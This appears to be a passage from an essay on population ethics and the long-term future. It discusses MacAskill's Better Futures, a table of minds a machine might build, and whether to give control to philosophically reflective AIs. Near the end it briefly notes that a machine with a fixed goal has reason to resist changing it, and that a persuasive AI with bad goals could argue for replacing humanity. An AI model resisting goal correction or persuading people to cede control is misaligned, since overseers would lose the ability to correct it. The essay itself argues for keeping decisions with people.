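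Moret does not conclude that anyone should try to carry out his proposal. Opponents might react in ways that left animals and digital minds worse off. A machine that valued digital minds might also create huge numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. This would be less likely if the machine had never cared about digital minds.

### What a mistaken population ethics could cost

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a civilisation could survive, become rich and please nearly everyone in it, yet lose most of the value it could have had. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best that is feasible. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would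 gain 72%.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that one reason for this pessimism is that mistakes may multiply instead of adding up. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Population ethics could be one such factor. On the total view, a peaceful natural paradise with a hundred billion happy people might achieve almost none of the possible value, because far more people could have existed. On a critical-level view, a vast population of happy but short-lived digital minds could be worse than nothing.

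The earlier resource model shows how bad such a mistake can be. The table gives the value of four populations in that model on the total view and on a critical-level view with the level set at 4. The first population is best on the total view, the second is best on the critical-level view, and the others are compromises.

| What the machine builds | Total view | Critical level of 4 |
|---|---|---|
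| 2,500 minds at 1 | 2,500 | −7,500 |
| 100 minds at 9 | 900 | 500 |
| Half the resources for each | 1,700 | −3,500 |
| 278 minds at 5 | about 1,390 | about 280 |

Splitting the resources works badly here because, on the critical-level view, the other half is a great loss. The last row shows the best population for a critical level of 2, which is the average that Greaves and Ord's method gives if the two views are equally likely. That population achieves about 56% of the best possible value on each view. A compromise between moral theories may therefore need to change which minds the machine makes, as well as how galaxies are divided between the theories.

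MacAskill measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction. On this scale, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction can be better than a guaranteed future that most of us would consider wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that taking such a gamble with other people's lives could still be wrong. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as barren, since such a future might be our own world without its harm and pain.

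Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a more basic complaint in criticising Saturationism, a population theory associated with MacAskill. It argues that a formal theory replaces an open argument among many people with the settled intuitions of a philosopher and a few collaborators, and that the people whose experience could test those intuitions have not been born. Cosmos Institute also published the essayist's reply to a reader, in which he says he has no objection to arguing for a vision of the future, only to building preferences into a formula and presenting the output as a discovery. This is a strong objection to giving a machine such a formula as its permanent goal, but a weaker one to using formulas to find out what our intuitions imply.

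### Waiting, and asking machines for advice

MacAskill opposes committing now to any particular vision of the future. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people think carefully before making major decisions. Bostrom and Shulman likewise advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that would remove the wish to reverse them.

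Waiting loses little value on the total view, for the same reason Bostrom gave for prioritising safety over speed. But somebody has to stop everyone else from acting in the meantime. MacAskill expects the first period of space settlement, which could begin within decades, to decide who controls nearly all the resources that anyone will ever reach. If a group waited while others launched probes, it would have almost no resources left to allocate. The machine must also remain willing to change its goal, and Bostrom argued that a machine with a fixed goal has reason to resist such a change.

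AIs might do some of the thinking faster. Matthew Adelstein would go further than using them as advisers, and Hendrycks criticised him for wanting to give control to philosophically reflective AIs. The argument for giving them control is that superhuman reasoners could find mistakes in ethics that people have missed for centuries, and would not need to favour humans out of habit. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs found the right moral view and acted on it.

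A highly intelligent AI may still have bad goals, and it could argue persuasively for whatever its training had led it to want. Bostrom and Shulman note that even if an AI were honest and objective, people would find this hard to verify, and those who disliked its conclusions might demand another AI that shared their beliefs. They suggest agreeing on how to build trustworthy advisers before anyone knows what the advisers will conclude, while each side still expects to be proved right. People could then read the AIs' arguments, check them against one another, and make the final decision themselves. This would be slower than handing over control, but people could still refuse if the advisers recommended replacing humanity.
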